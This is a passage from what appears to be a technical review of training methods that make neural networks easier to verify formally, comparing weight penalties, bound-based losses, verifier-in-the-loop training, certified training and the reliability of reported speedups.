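Tsay's more realistic test is a facility-location problem. A planner decides which of 50 facilities to open before knowing customer demand, and the network predicts 50 quantiles of the resulting cost. The MILP then chooses the facilities that minimise the opening cost plus a mix of average and worst-case predicted cost. Tsay trained 20 networks per setting, and these are the means for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons each. A lower prediction loss is better.

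| Penalty and weight | Prediction loss | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Subproblems | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 125 | 2,469,370 | 270,161 | 702 |
| ℓ1, 0.0001 | 2.87 | 104 | 7,634 | 44 | 0.61 |
| Bound width, 0.01 | 2.86 | 19 | 756 | 4 | 0.19 |
| Stable neuron, 0.01 | 2.86 | 30 | 1,201 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Gap, 0.01 | 8.76 | 125 | 14,304 | 64,183 | 50 |
| Bound width and gap, 0.001 | 2.91 | 48 | 398 | 1 | 0.39 |
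| Bound width and gap, 0.01 | 23.18 | 23 | 183 | 1 | 0.06 |

This is stronger evidence than the test functions provide, because the bound-width penalty made the search 3,700 times faster while predictions improved slightly. The network in the last row is the fastest to optimise because its predictions are no longer useful, so solve time alone is a misleading measure.

Adding linear programs to training did not help here, since the bound-width penalty was faster and more accurate without them. The ℓ1 penalty also did well. With three hidden layers, the bound-width and ℓ1 penalties gave nearly equal prediction loss and solve times of 0.10 and 0.54 seconds, compared with 18 seconds without any penalty. With 75 facilities and five layers, even an ℓ2 penalty, which is proportional to the squared weights, cut the solve time from 1,395 seconds to 1.3 without raising the loss.

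### How far ordinary weight penalties get

In 2025, Plate and colleagues had already found large gains from an ℓ1 penalty. They trained networks with one to ten hidden layers on the same three functions and gave Gurobi 300 seconds per run. They ran Gurobi twice on each of the 180 networks at each ℓ1 weight, once with IBP bounds and once with tighter ones, for a total of 360 runs per weight. The table compares these with the matching runs on networks trained without the penalty, of which Gurobi solved 151. The time ratios include only pairs in which Gurobi solved both runs, so they leave out the hardest cases.

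| ℓ1 weight | Solved, of 360 | Bound width, relative | Extra stable neurons (points) | Time, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 287 | 0.26 | 21 | 0.28 |
| 0.000001 | 326 | 0.13 | 15 | 0.21 |
| 0.00001 | 352 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.11 |
| 0.0001 | 358 | 0.02 | 22 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 349 | 0.01 | 38 | 0.03 |

From the first row to the third, the gain in stable neurons shrinks by almost half, but the networks become faster to solve. Solve time follows the bound width more closely than it follows the number of stable neurons. Large weights reduced accuracy, especially for Ackley's function.

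Dropout had the opposite effect. It switches off random neurons during training, which makes the network spread its computation over redundant neurons. On one of the functions, dropout made the bounds about 13 to 15 times wider and the search about five times slower.

Narrower bounds don't always help, however. Plate and colleagues rescaled the weights of trained networks without changing what they compute, which cut the mean bound width to 39% of its original value but the solve time only to 94%. Rescaling alone can therefore lower a bound-width penalty, as it can RS loss. When they kept the weights and computed tighter bounds with linear programs, the width fell to 54% and the time to 57%. Clipped ReLUs roughly halved the widths but saved only 3% to 7% of the time, probably because each one needs a second 0/1 variable.

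Tsay's comparison probably makes ℓ1 look worse than it is. His lowest ℓ1 coefficient was 0.0001, the same as for the other penalties, but ℓ1 sums over all the network's weights while his penalties average over neurons, so the same coefficient doesn't make them equally strong. Plate and colleagues (2026) used an ℓ1 coefficient of 0.00001 on a five-layer network for one of Tsay's functions, over a larger input box. The mean solve time fell from 147 to 10 seconds, and the error fell slightly. The number of linear pieces in the network's function rose from 6,717 to 8,560, so a simpler function can't explain the speedup.

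They saw even larger effects on surrogates for chemical processes, which had eight layers of 30 neurons. For a process that converts carbon dioxide to carbon monoxide, Gurobi solved one of five ordinary networks within 7,200 seconds, and the mean time was 6,716 seconds. When the networks were trained with an ℓ1 weight of 0.0001, Gurobi solved all five in 0.39 seconds on average, but their mean absolute error rose from 0.0005 to 0.0009. For biomass gasification, Gurobi solved none of the ordinary networks and all of the ℓ1 networks, taking 19 seconds on average for the latter, and the error was almost the same.

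So a well-chosen ℓ1 penalty can also give a speedup of four orders of magnitude. Neither study compares such a penalty with Tsay's on the same networks, so it is unclear how much his penalties add beyond being easier to tune.

### If the network is already trained

Plate and colleagues (2026) mainly propose a method for networks that can't be retrained. It shifts the biases of neurons that are almost always on or almost always off across sampled inputs, merges neurons that behave almost identically, and corrects later biases for the average error. Gurobi could then solve all five ordinary gasification networks, and the whole procedure took about 154 seconds per network. The error doubled, from 0.0011 to 0.0022. On the ℓ1 networks, the same edit cut the solve time from 19 to 2.5 seconds but took 15.5 seconds itself, so it saved only about a second on a single solve.

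Another option is to keep the network and change the encoding. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) notes that tighter encodings may require solving fewer subproblems but are often much larger. Tsay's penalties target the big-M encoding, and he leaves similar penalties for tighter encodings to future work.

### From surrogates to classifiers

Tsay's networks predict numbers, and the solver optimises each network over one known input box, whereas a robustness verifier checks a classifier in a small region around each of many images. Training for this kind of verification would need separate bounds for every image, and the gap penalty would need linear programs as large as the classifier. Tsay's largest network has 250 ReLUs, while the small MNIST networks in earlier sections have 4,804.

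A verifier also needs less than an optimiser, because it can stop once its lower bound is above zero, without finding the minimum. A loose relaxation is good enough for an image that the network classifies by a wide margin, so shrinking the gap there may reduce accuracy without saving time. Tsay's penalties don't depend on this margin, whereas certified training penalises a bound on the worst-case loss. Smaller regions also make the bounds narrower from the start, so there could be less to gain from training. Tsay drew the same distinction between the two settings but ran no experiments on classifiers.

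## What is gained by running a verifier during training?

Tsay's penalties tighten bounds over one fixed input box, whether or not proving the property requires tighter bounds there. A verifier can show where they are needed. When it fails to prove a property, it has found either an input that violates the property or a part of the region where its bounds are too loose. Several groups therefore alternate between training and verification, using each failure to guide the next round of training.

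### The loop and its two kinds of feedback

The basic loop has four steps:

1. Train the network.
2. Run a verifier on the specification.
3. If the verifier finds a proof, stop.
4. Otherwise, turn what it found into new training data or a new loss term, and go back to step 1.

Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis when the feedback consists of inputs that violate the specification. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses such a loop to train functions that mark out a set of states a controlled system can always stay within. Its verifier splits every box of states that it can't prove safe until the boxes reach a minimum size, then adds the centres of the failing boxes to the training data. The loop may never succeed, but if the verifier accepts a network, the proof covers the whole continuous state space. *A General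 Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) instead writes the specification into the loss and skips step 2, and acknowledges that such losses provide almost no formal guarantees.

Counterexamples stop helping once the property is true, even if it is still hard to prove. The earlier network, y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), is positive for every x between −1 and 1, so there are no counterexamples to train on. But the relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.15, so the verifier still has to split.

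The alternative is to train on the bound itself. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues note that the verifier's linear bounds, like those from IBP, have gradients. The example network is already correct, but its loss under max(0, −bound) is 0.15, so gradient descent would still change it. Splitting the region at x = 0 gives bounds of 0.1 and 0.6 on the two halves, which reduces the loss to zero.

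Training with exact output sets would remove the looseness, but it is practical only for small networks. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) shows that this works for networks with up to 240 neurons.

### Splitting the region during training

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines training on bounds with splitting. Its method, CT-BaB, trains a controller to return a system to an equilibrium, such as hovering in place for a drone. It also trains a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like function that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

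The property concerns a box B of states and a threshold ρ. For every state x in B with V(x) < ρ, the next state x′ must satisfy

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and x′ in B,

where κ is a fixed positive constant. V then shrinks by at least the factor 1 − κ at every step, so the system converges to the equilibrium from any state where V is below ρ. The verifier has to check only one step to cover all future time. The states in B with V below ρ form the certified region.

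Let g(x) measure the violation, so that g is positive only if V(x) < ρ and one of the two conditions fails. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Cut B into a grid of cells, with roughly as many cells as a training batch holds (30,000).
2. Compute an upper bound on g for each cell, and adjust both networks to lower the bounds that are above zero.
3. After each epoch, halve every cell whose bound is still positive. Cut it along the input that gives the two halves the lowest total loss.
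4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nearly every cell has a bound of zero or less.
5. Load the cells into α,β-CROWN, which keeps splitting the ones that are still unproved.

The loss also includes a small term for violations found by PGD and a term that rewards a large certified region. Without the second term, training could satisfy the property by making V large almost everywhere, leaving almost no states to check.

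The guarantee comes from step 5 rather than from training alone, which left up to 6% of the cells unproved. The guarantee covers every state in the certified region, provided the equations of motion describe the real system correctly.

### Larger regions and faster proofs

The table compares CT-BaB with the best earlier method, a counterexample-guided one that Lujie Yang and colleagues published in 2024. Both used α,β-CROWN for the final proof. "From scratch" means the verifier started from the whole box instead of the training cells. Region sizes are volumes in each system's own units, so they are comparable only within a row.

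| System | Inputs | Earlier method, time | CT-BaB from scratch | CT-BaB with cells | Region, earlier → CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 239 → 505 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 25 s | 12.0 s | 2.2 s | 187 → 458 |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 2 | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 18.3 → 20.8 |
| Path tracking, weak steering | 2 | 34 s | 17.2 s | 3.6 s | 10.5 → 14.0 |
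| Pendulum, sensor output only | 4 | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 6.3 → 12.2 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 3.3 → 54.4 |
| Planar quadrotor, sensor output only | 8 | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ → 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the "sensor output only" rows, the controller doesn't see the true state, so another network estimates it. The verifier must also cover the estimation errors, which doubles the number of inputs for a given state.

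Shi and colleagues also verified a controller for a cart balancing a pole (four inputs) in 2.7 seconds and one for an aircraft that takes off vertically (six inputs) in 16 seconds. The earlier method has no published networks for these two systems.

The gains in volume sound larger than they are. In the last row, the region is 164 times larger, but it has eight dimensions, so stretching it by a factor of 1.9 in each direction would increase its volume by the same amount. The larger region still fills only about 0.1% of the box. For the quadrotor with six inputs, the certified region fills about 1% of the box, compared with 88% for the pendulum with a strong motor.

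Low input dimension matters because the cells must cover the whole box, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even with six inputs, training on the quadrotor ended with 29 million cells. For the version with eight inputs, α,β-CROWN then worked through another 2.7 billion subproblems, although the controller has only eight neurons per hidden layer. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on neurons instead to reach higher dimensions, but they haven't tested this.

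### Specifications for parts of a computer system

Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, apply the loop to networks that replace parts of databases and operating systems. These networks also have few inputs, usually fewer than a dozen. The verifier is Neurify, which combines interval bounds with linear programming. Ouroboros accepts three kinds of specification:

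- **Output range:** a database index must predict where a key is stored to within 1,000 positions. If key 500 is in position 20 and the next key, 530, is in position 21, the prediction for any key between them must lie between −980 and 1,021.
- **Monotonicity:** the predicted delay of a storage device must never fall as its queue gets longer. The verifier bounds the network's gradient and splits the region until the sign is clear.
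- **Probability:** a filter that checks whether an item belongs to a set may wrongly accept at most 2.5% of the items outside it. The verifier adds up the volume of the boxes it has proved until they cover the required share of the input space.

The first two give a guarantee for every input in the specified range. The third guarantees only a share of those inputs, calculated by treating them as evenly distributed unless the user supplies another distribution.

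Ouroboros speeds up the loop of training and verification in two main ways. The verifier returns several counterexamples from different parts of the region, and the system samples more training points around them. Before each full verification, the system also tests the network on old counterexamples and returns to training if it still fails on any of them. Some counterexamples have no known correct output, so the system penalizes the violation instead. If the output must stay below 10, for example, it adds the loss max(f(x) − 10, 0).

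The table gives the total time in seconds to produce a finished network. The limit was 600 seconds. The plain loop adds only the counterexamples.

| Task | Training without verification | Plain loop | Ouroboros | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 34 | 47 | 47 | 1.0× |
| Memory manager | 5 | 175 | 25 | 7.0× |
| Query size estimate | 19 | 114 | 43 | 2.7× |
| Storage delay | 3 | 90 | 47 | 1.9× |
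| Set membership filter | 1 | over 600 | 474 | over 1.3× |

The average speedup is 2.8×, but the memory manager raises it considerably. The median is 1.9×. These figures measure the whole loop, so they don't show that the final networks are easier to verify. The index gained nothing because its largest network already met the specification after the first round.

The specifications reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. On ordinary test data, the verified networks scored between 0.9 points lower and 1.6 points higher than networks trained without verification. The memory manager and the storage task each gained 1.6 points. Wei and colleagues attribute the storage gain to the monotonicity rule, which matches how delays behave. For the membership filter, the share of wrongly accepted items fell from 56.2% to 2.2%.

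### Putting ease of verification in the loss

Lin, Ivanov and colleagues (2022), in *T4V*, propose a general recipe, "training for verification", that runs no verifier during training. The user picks a property of networks that makes a given verifier faster, writes a loss L_v that encourages it, and minimises

α·L_o + (1 − α)·L_v,

where L_o is the original loss. Lowering α gives more weight to ease of verification. RS loss fits this pattern, with stable ReLUs as the property.

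The property that Lin and colleagues test is that all weights in a layer have the same sign. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and a network without activations computes

a = x₁ + x₂, b = 3x₁ + 3x₂, y = 5a − 3b.

Then y = −4x₁ − 4x₂, which lies within ±0.08, but IBP gives ±0.28 because it ignores that a and b depend on the same inputs. Lin and colleagues prove that this error disappears if every layer's weights have the same sign.

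However, removing the error doesn't make the bounds narrower. With y = 5a + 3b, IBP still gives ±0.28, and this bound is now exact only because the true range has grown to match it. The practical benefit may therefore come from L_v penalising the size of all weights, negative ones nine times as heavily, since smaller weights do narrow the bounds. Lin and colleagues don't compare L_v with an ordinary weight penalty, which would help separate the effect of smaller weights from that of removing the error.

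They verified small MNIST networks with Fast-and-Complete, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. As α fell, the share of queries that ended in a proof or a counterexample within that limit rose to as much as 90% for networks with two hidden layers, usually with some loss of accuracy. With five hidden layers, accuracy fell more, and when the original loss also trained for robustness, results varied widely between training runs once α was too low.

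The guarantee is much narrower than for CT-BaB or Ouroboros. Each proof covers only the small region around one test image, so images that the verifier hasn't checked have no guarantee.

### Networks that serve only as proofs

The Lyapunov function in CT-BaB exists so that a verifier can check it, and it plays no part in control. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) uses small networks in the same way to prove properties of digital circuits. To prove that a counter eventually reaches 60, for example, one can give each state a whole number that falls at every step until then, such as 60 minus the current count. For harder properties, a network computes this number and also marks out the states that the circuit can reach.

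Gurobi finds integer weights for the network that satisfy the conditions on all examples so far. Another solver, Bitwuzla, then checks every possible state of the circuit and returns any counterexamples as new examples. If no weights satisfy the conditions, the method adds a neuron and tries again. The networks use sign activations, which keep the training problem linear apart from its integer variables.

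The method proved 554 of 634 properties within five hours each. It proved 192 of the 219 properties requiring that something eventually happen, compared with 180 for the best conventional tool. It proved 190 of the 206 properties requiring that something never happen, while two conventional tools proved all 206. The circuits are textbook designs, so the results may not hold for industrial ones.

### Does the loop fit a network to one verifier?

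A network trained on one verifier's bounds may be easy only for that verifier. Lin and colleagues expect the most useful property to depend on both the verifier and the task. CT-BaB uses the same bounding method in training as in the final proof, and Shi and colleagues tried no other verifier. On their largest system, even α,β-CROWN ran out of time when it started from scratch, but it succeeded when it started from the training cells.

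CT-BaB networks were also faster to verify from scratch on the other systems in the table, by a factor of about two on the small systems and 27 on the quadrotor with six inputs. Li and colleagues' tutorial, which shares two authors with the CT-BaB paper, reports only a fivefold speedup on the planar quadrotor and doesn't describe the setup.

Fitting a network to one verifier affects speed but not correctness, because a sound proof holds whichever program finds it. Giacobbe and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using different solvers for training and checking. They also tried three other solvers in place of Gurobi for training. Z3 completed 96% of the tasks and Gurobi 87%, but Gurobi was seven times faster on average on the tasks it completed.

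The added training time is easier to measure. For the quadrotor with six inputs, CT-BaB increased training from 8 minutes to 1.5 hours, so the total time rose from 1.2 to 1.5 hours even though the proof was faster. With eight inputs, the total fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours. Among the three smaller systems with published totals, the total fell for two and rose for one. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) still verifies only after training. It trains on attacks, then uses α,β-CROWN to test larger and smaller regions and find the largest one that α,β-CROWN can verify.

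Training on bounds can also be slower than training on counterexamples. Wei and colleagues tried both on a database index with 145,000 keys. Training on counterexamples produced a verified network in 4 hours, while training with a loss based on bounds hadn't produced one after 24. But that loss was the squared distance between the computed bound and the allowed limit, so it also penalised bounds safely within the limit. CT-BaB's loss stops penalising a cell once it is proved, which may partly explain why it did better.

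## Does certified training already give networks that are easy to verify?

CT-BaB is a form of certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss over a region. Researchers mostly use certified training to make image classifiers robust, with one small region around each training image. The loss has no term for stable neurons, yet Tjeng and colleagues found that an MNIST network with certified training had less than a quarter as many unstable ReLUs as an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. If certified training stabilises neurons anyway, it is an alternative to RS loss and similar methods, and it also makes the network more robust.

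### Why a worst-case bound favours stable neurons

The simplest version uses IBP. For every wrong label j, IBP gives a lower bound mⱼ on the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the score of j. The training loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)).

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, computed as if all the worst margins occurred at once. Adversarial training uses the same formula but computes the margins at an attacked image.

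Suppose the earlier example, y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), is the margin of a two-label classifier. The bounds are (−0.5, 1.5) for the first neuron and (−1, 1) for the second, so the IBP bound on y is

0.1 + max(0, l₁) − max(0, u₂) = 0.1 + 0 − 1 = −0.9.

Training can raise this bound by lowering u₂. If the second neuron's bias falls by 1, u₂ reaches zero, the neuron is always off, and the bound rises to 0.1. The neuron becomes stable even though the loss only rewarded a better bound. Shrinking the neuron's outgoing weight would also raise the bound, but would leave the neuron unstable. Lowering the bias also changes the function, so y at x = 1 is now 1.6 instead of 0.6.

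The first neuron is still unstable. The loss has no gradient with respect to l₁, because max(0, l₁) is flat at −0.5. RS loss would keep pushing that neuron toward stability, but the verifier can now prove the property from the IBP bound without any search. Certified training can save time even where neurons stay unstable. In Tjeng and colleagues' comparison, bounds alone ruled out about twice as many wrong labels for the certified network as for the adversarially trained one.

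IBP also favors neurons that are always off over neurons that are always on, because a neuron that is always off outputs exactly zero, while one that is always on passes its whole interval to the next layer. A network with too many dead neurons can't learn much, which may be why *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) trains with a term that balances the effects of active and inactive ReLUs in each layer. A second term keeps the bounds from exploding with depth.

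### The comparison of 2018

Xiao and colleagues compared their RS networks with the best single networks published by three groups, led by Wong, Dvijotham and Mirman. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then verified accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset and ε | RS loss | Wong | Dvijotham | Mirman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.68, 94.33 | 98.92, 96.33 | 98.80, 95.56 | 99.00, 96.60 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.10, 89.79 | 95.06, 80.29 | – | – |
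| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.33, 80.68 | 85.13, 56.90 | – | 96.60, 82.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 61.12, 45.93 | 68.28, 53.89 | – | 62.00, 52.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.45, 20.27 | 28.67, 21.78 | 48.64, 26.67 | 54.20, 35.20 |

Certified training did better than RS loss at the smallest MNIST radius and on CIFAR-10. At the two larger MNIST radii, RS loss did much better than Wong's method in both kinds of accuracy. Mirman's lead at ε = 0.3 is too small to mean much, because it was measured on 500 images.

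The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. Mirman's CIFAR-10 results used slightly smaller radii (1.785/255 and 7.65/255), as did Dvijotham's result at 8/255. But the certified groups used incomplete verifiers, while the RS networks were checked with a MILP verifier for up to 120 seconds per image. A complete verifier could have raised the certified scores but not lowered them.

In 2018 Gowal and colleagues trained networks with IBP and checked them with a MILP verifier. Xiao and colleagues mention this as later work that also led to provably robust networks.

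The RS and certified networks differ less in their counts of unstable neurons than in their accuracies. On the small MNIST layout at ε = 0.1, the RS network had 101 unstable ReLUs per image, against 121 for the certified network that Tjeng and colleagues tested with the same MILP verifier. So the RS loss, which was designed for stability, left only slightly fewer ReLUs unstable than certified training, whose loss was not designed for it.

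Xiao and colleagues argue for RS loss on the grounds that it can be added to any training procedure and should help any MILP-based verifier. The certified methods of the time were less general. Each paired a training loss with a matching incomplete verifier, which worked poorly on networks trained with a different method. When Raghunathan and colleagues ran their verifier on a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, it proved fewer than 10% of images robust, and the reverse combination did just as badly. This is a good argument against relying on a matched incomplete verifier, but a weaker one against certified training itself, since a complete verifier can check certified networks too.

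### Stability by training method

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) measured stability under six kinds of training. It studies proof sharing, a way to speed up thousands of related queries about one image. The verifier stores a box of activations at some layer for which it has already proved the property. If a later query's activations at that layer fit inside the box, the proof is finished.

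A single box can cover many queries only if mostly the same neurons are stable in all of them. Das and colleagues therefore computed the share of neurons in each layer that are stable in at least a given share of the queries. They used networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, and 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The main test had 1,000 queries per image, each allowing arbitrary changes to between 1 and 30 randomly chosen pixels.

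Two of the networks had ordinary and PGD training. The other four had certified objectives:

- SABR computes IBP bounds over a small box around an attacked image instead of the whole region.
- TAPS combines IBP with PGD to estimate the worst-case loss more closely.
- CURE trains for several norms at once.
- Certified patch defence trains against changes to one patch of the image.

In most networks, few first-layer neurons were stable across nearly all queries, and the share was higher in later layers. The SABR and TAPS networks trained on MNIST had a high share even in the first layer, but those trained on CIFAR-10 did not. CURE's MNIST network had many neurons that were stable in most queries but fewer that were stable in almost all of them.

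The CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary and PGD training had early layers that were highly stable across queries, even without certified training. The kind of perturbation may explain this. Suppose a first-layer neuron has 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and an input of 0.5 on the original image. Ten pixels are multiplied by only 30 of those weights, so changing them can shift the neuron's input by at most 0.3, and the neuron is stable. Changing every pixel by up to 8/255 can shift the input by 0.96, which makes the neuron unstable. The results therefore can't be carried over to ordinary robustness queries, for which Das and colleagues give no counts.

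Stored proofs were generally more reusable for the certified networks. On MNIST, about 80% of queries fitted the stored box at layer 2 with TAPS, but fewer than 60% did with certified patch defence. Rates were lower with ordinary and PGD training, mainly in early layers on MNIST and in every layer on CIFAR-10.

But networks trained to be certified for small changes to every pixel weren't always easier to verify for large changes to a few pixels. In a later experiment with 750,000 queries about ten images, the incomplete verifier DeepZ proved 96.5% of queries for the ordinary MNIST network and only 44.5% for CURE's. On CIFAR-10, it proved 54.3% for the ordinary network and 94.8% for CURE's. The networks differed in size as well as training. Das and colleagues left SABR and TAPS out of that experiment because the verifier could prove far fewer of their queries.

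### A penalty designed for branch-and-bound

Networks trained directly on an upper bound usually gain little from a verifier more accurate than the one used in training. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, took this as a reason to train differently when a complete verifier will do the final check. Their method, IBP-R, starts from adversarial training and makes two changes. The attack covers a region at least 1.6 times as wide as the one to be verified, so that the network ends up with a larger margin. The loss also includes the area of every ReLU's relaxation triangle, computed from IBP bounds:

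½ · max(0, −l) · max(0, u).

Unlike RS loss, this penalty doesn't flatten when bounds are wide. For bounds of (−10, 10), its slope is −5 in l and 5 in u. But training can still lower it, as with RS loss, just by rescaling a neuron's weights.

One variant drops the area penalty for any training image on which the attack succeeds. A verifier refutes the property for such an image by finding a counterexample, so tight bounds wouldn't help.

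The table compares IBP-R with published CIFAR-10 results. CROWN-IBP is a certified training method that combines IBP with linear bounds. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by verified accuracy.

| Training | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| RS loss (2018) | 61.1, 45.9 | 40.5, 20.3 |
| IBP-R | 78.2, 62.0 | 51.4, 27.9 |
| IBP | 66.8, 52.9 | 48.3, 34.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5, 54.0 | 54.5, 30.5 |

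At the small radius, IBP-R beat both certified methods by at least 8 points in verified accuracy and almost 7 in standard accuracy, with a network about one eighth the size. At the larger radius, certified training gave higher verified accuracy, which De Palma and colleagues suspect was partly because their network was smaller. The RS figures come from an older verifier with a much shorter time limit, so the gap between RS loss and IBP-R is weak evidence for comparing the two penalties.

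IBP-R networks were also slow to verify. With a limit of 1,800 seconds, the mean time per correctly classified image was 113 seconds at 2/255, and 5.7% of images timed out. With the variant at 8/255, the mean was 237 seconds and 12.6% timed out.

### How much depends on the complete verifier

Later certified methods mix adversarial and certified training. The simplest loss in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, called MTL-IBP, is

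(1 − α)·(adversarial loss) + α·(IBP loss).

If the attacked margin is 2 and the IBP bound is −4, the two losses are 0.13 and 4.02. With α = 0.5 the total is 2.07, almost all from the bound, while with α = 0.004 it is 0.14 and comes mostly from the attack. A related loss, CC-IBP, mixes the margins instead of the losses.

The best α depends on the perturbation radius ε. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP used α = 0.5 at ε = 8/255 and α = 0.004 at ε = 2/255. At 8/255, IBP alone proved 34.61% of images robust. A complete branch-and-bound verifier, given up to 1,800 seconds per image, raised this by less than one point, to 35.44%.

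It probably adds more at 2/255, where training puts little weight on the bound. Verification times are consistent with this. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) estimates that verifying CC-IBP networks on the CIFAR-10 test set takes about 20 hours at 2/255 and 1.7 hours at 8/255. Part of the difference is that the network for 8/255 misclassifies more images, which need no verification.

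On TinyImageNet (200 classes of small photographs), CC-IBP reached 26.39% verified accuracy at ε = 1/255 with branch-and-bound, a complete verifier. It had already passed the previous record of 22.16% with incomplete verifiers alone, so branch-and-bound added at most about 4 points.

A complete verifier can't make up for training that ignores verification. De Palma trained certified "student" networks whose last hidden layer also had to imitate that of an adversarially trained "teacher" with the same architecture. A branch-and-bound verifier was then run on both, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. Each table cell lists the teacher's result first.

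| Dataset and ε | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Verified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2 → 81.6 | 73.3 → 70.7 | 1.2 → 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2 → 55.1 | 41.6 → 36.8 | 0.0 → 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2 → 43.8 | 34.2 → 32.3 | 17.4 → 32.6 |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | 40.3 → 28.2 | 25.3 → 17.9 | 0.0 → 5.6 |

Verified accuracy covers only the first 500 images, so it can exceed accuracy under attack, as it does in the third row. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher resisted attack on more images than the student, but the verifier could prove almost none of them robust. The CIFAR-10 teachers had a heavier ℓ1 penalty than the students, so sparser weights probably don't explain the students' higher verified accuracy.

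At 2/255, adding imitation of the teacher to CC-IBP raised average standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and verified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, but it also increased the estimated verification time by 55%. The newest certified methods therefore give up some ease of verification to gain accuracy.

### Comparisons on equal terms

In the most closely matched comparison, De Palma retrained IBP-R alongside three certified methods, using the same architecture, verifier and 600-second limit for all four. The results are means over at least four training runs, with standard accuracy listed first.

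| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP-R | 79.6, 60.8 | 41.1, 26.0 |
| SABR | 79.4, 63.5 | 41.1, 26.5 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9, 63.2 | 41.2, 26.4 |
| CC-IBP | 79.8, 63.5 | 41.3, 26.5 |

Standard accuracy is nearly equal, so the certified methods' lead of 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 is a real advantage. On TinyImageNet, the difference is within the uncertainty. De Palma didn't retrain IBP-R for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 because its earlier results at that setting were much worse.

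The closest comparison for RS loss is the pruning study by Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), which ran β-CROWN on CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. At about 61% standard accuracy, the pruned network from certified training had twice the verified accuracy of the pruned network from adversarial training with normalised RS loss, and verification was about 20 times faster. The networks kept different shares of their weights, but the gap is large. Adding the normalised loss to certified training raised verified accuracy by only about one point.

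These results weaken the claim that stability methods lose less accuracy than certified training. The claim was true of some MNIST settings in 2018, when RS loss at ε = 0.3 kept 12 points more standard accuracy than Wong's method. By 2023, MTL-IBP had reached 98.80% standard and 93.62% verified accuracy at that radius, though with a larger network and a newer verifier. Certified training still loses a lot of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the student above is 23 points less accurate than its teacher. However, no stability method has combined the teacher's accuracy with high verified accuracy at that radius.

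Liu and colleagues tested neuron behaviour consistency at several radii, but their results don't show a clear advantage over certified training. They never tested above the training radius, and any proof for a certified network also covers every smaller radius. The better argument for stability methods is that they can be added to an existing training procedure without replacing its loss.

Liu and colleagues didn't compare their method with certified training. Training the same networks with CC-IBP or SABR, and comparing the results at matched standard accuracy, would show whether penalising inconsistent neurons has any advantage over training on the bound. Maximum-margin regularisation and linearity grafting haven't been tested this way either.

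## Can the reported speedups be trusted and compared?

Comparing NBC with certified training would be fair only if the networks were equally accurate, and the same is true of any speedup. Even for a single pair of networks, the ratio of their mean verification times can be far from the true speedup, mainly because of timeouts.

### What a timeout does to an average

Suppose a verifier with a 120-second limit runs ten queries on an ordinary network. It solves five in 2 seconds each and times out on the other five. If a timeout counts as 120 seconds, the mean is

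(5·2 + 5·120)/10 = 61 seconds.

The true mean is unknown because the last five queries were stopped at the time limit. It would be 66 seconds if each needed 130 seconds to finish, and 1,801 seconds if each needed an hour.

If special training lets the verifier solve each of the five hard queries in 100 seconds, the mean falls to 51 seconds and the measured speedup is 1.2. The true speedup is 1.3 if each hard query would have taken 130 seconds on the ordinary network, and 35 if each would have taken an hour. Leaving timeouts out of the average is more misleading, because the ordinary network's mean is then 2 seconds and the improved network looks 25 times slower.

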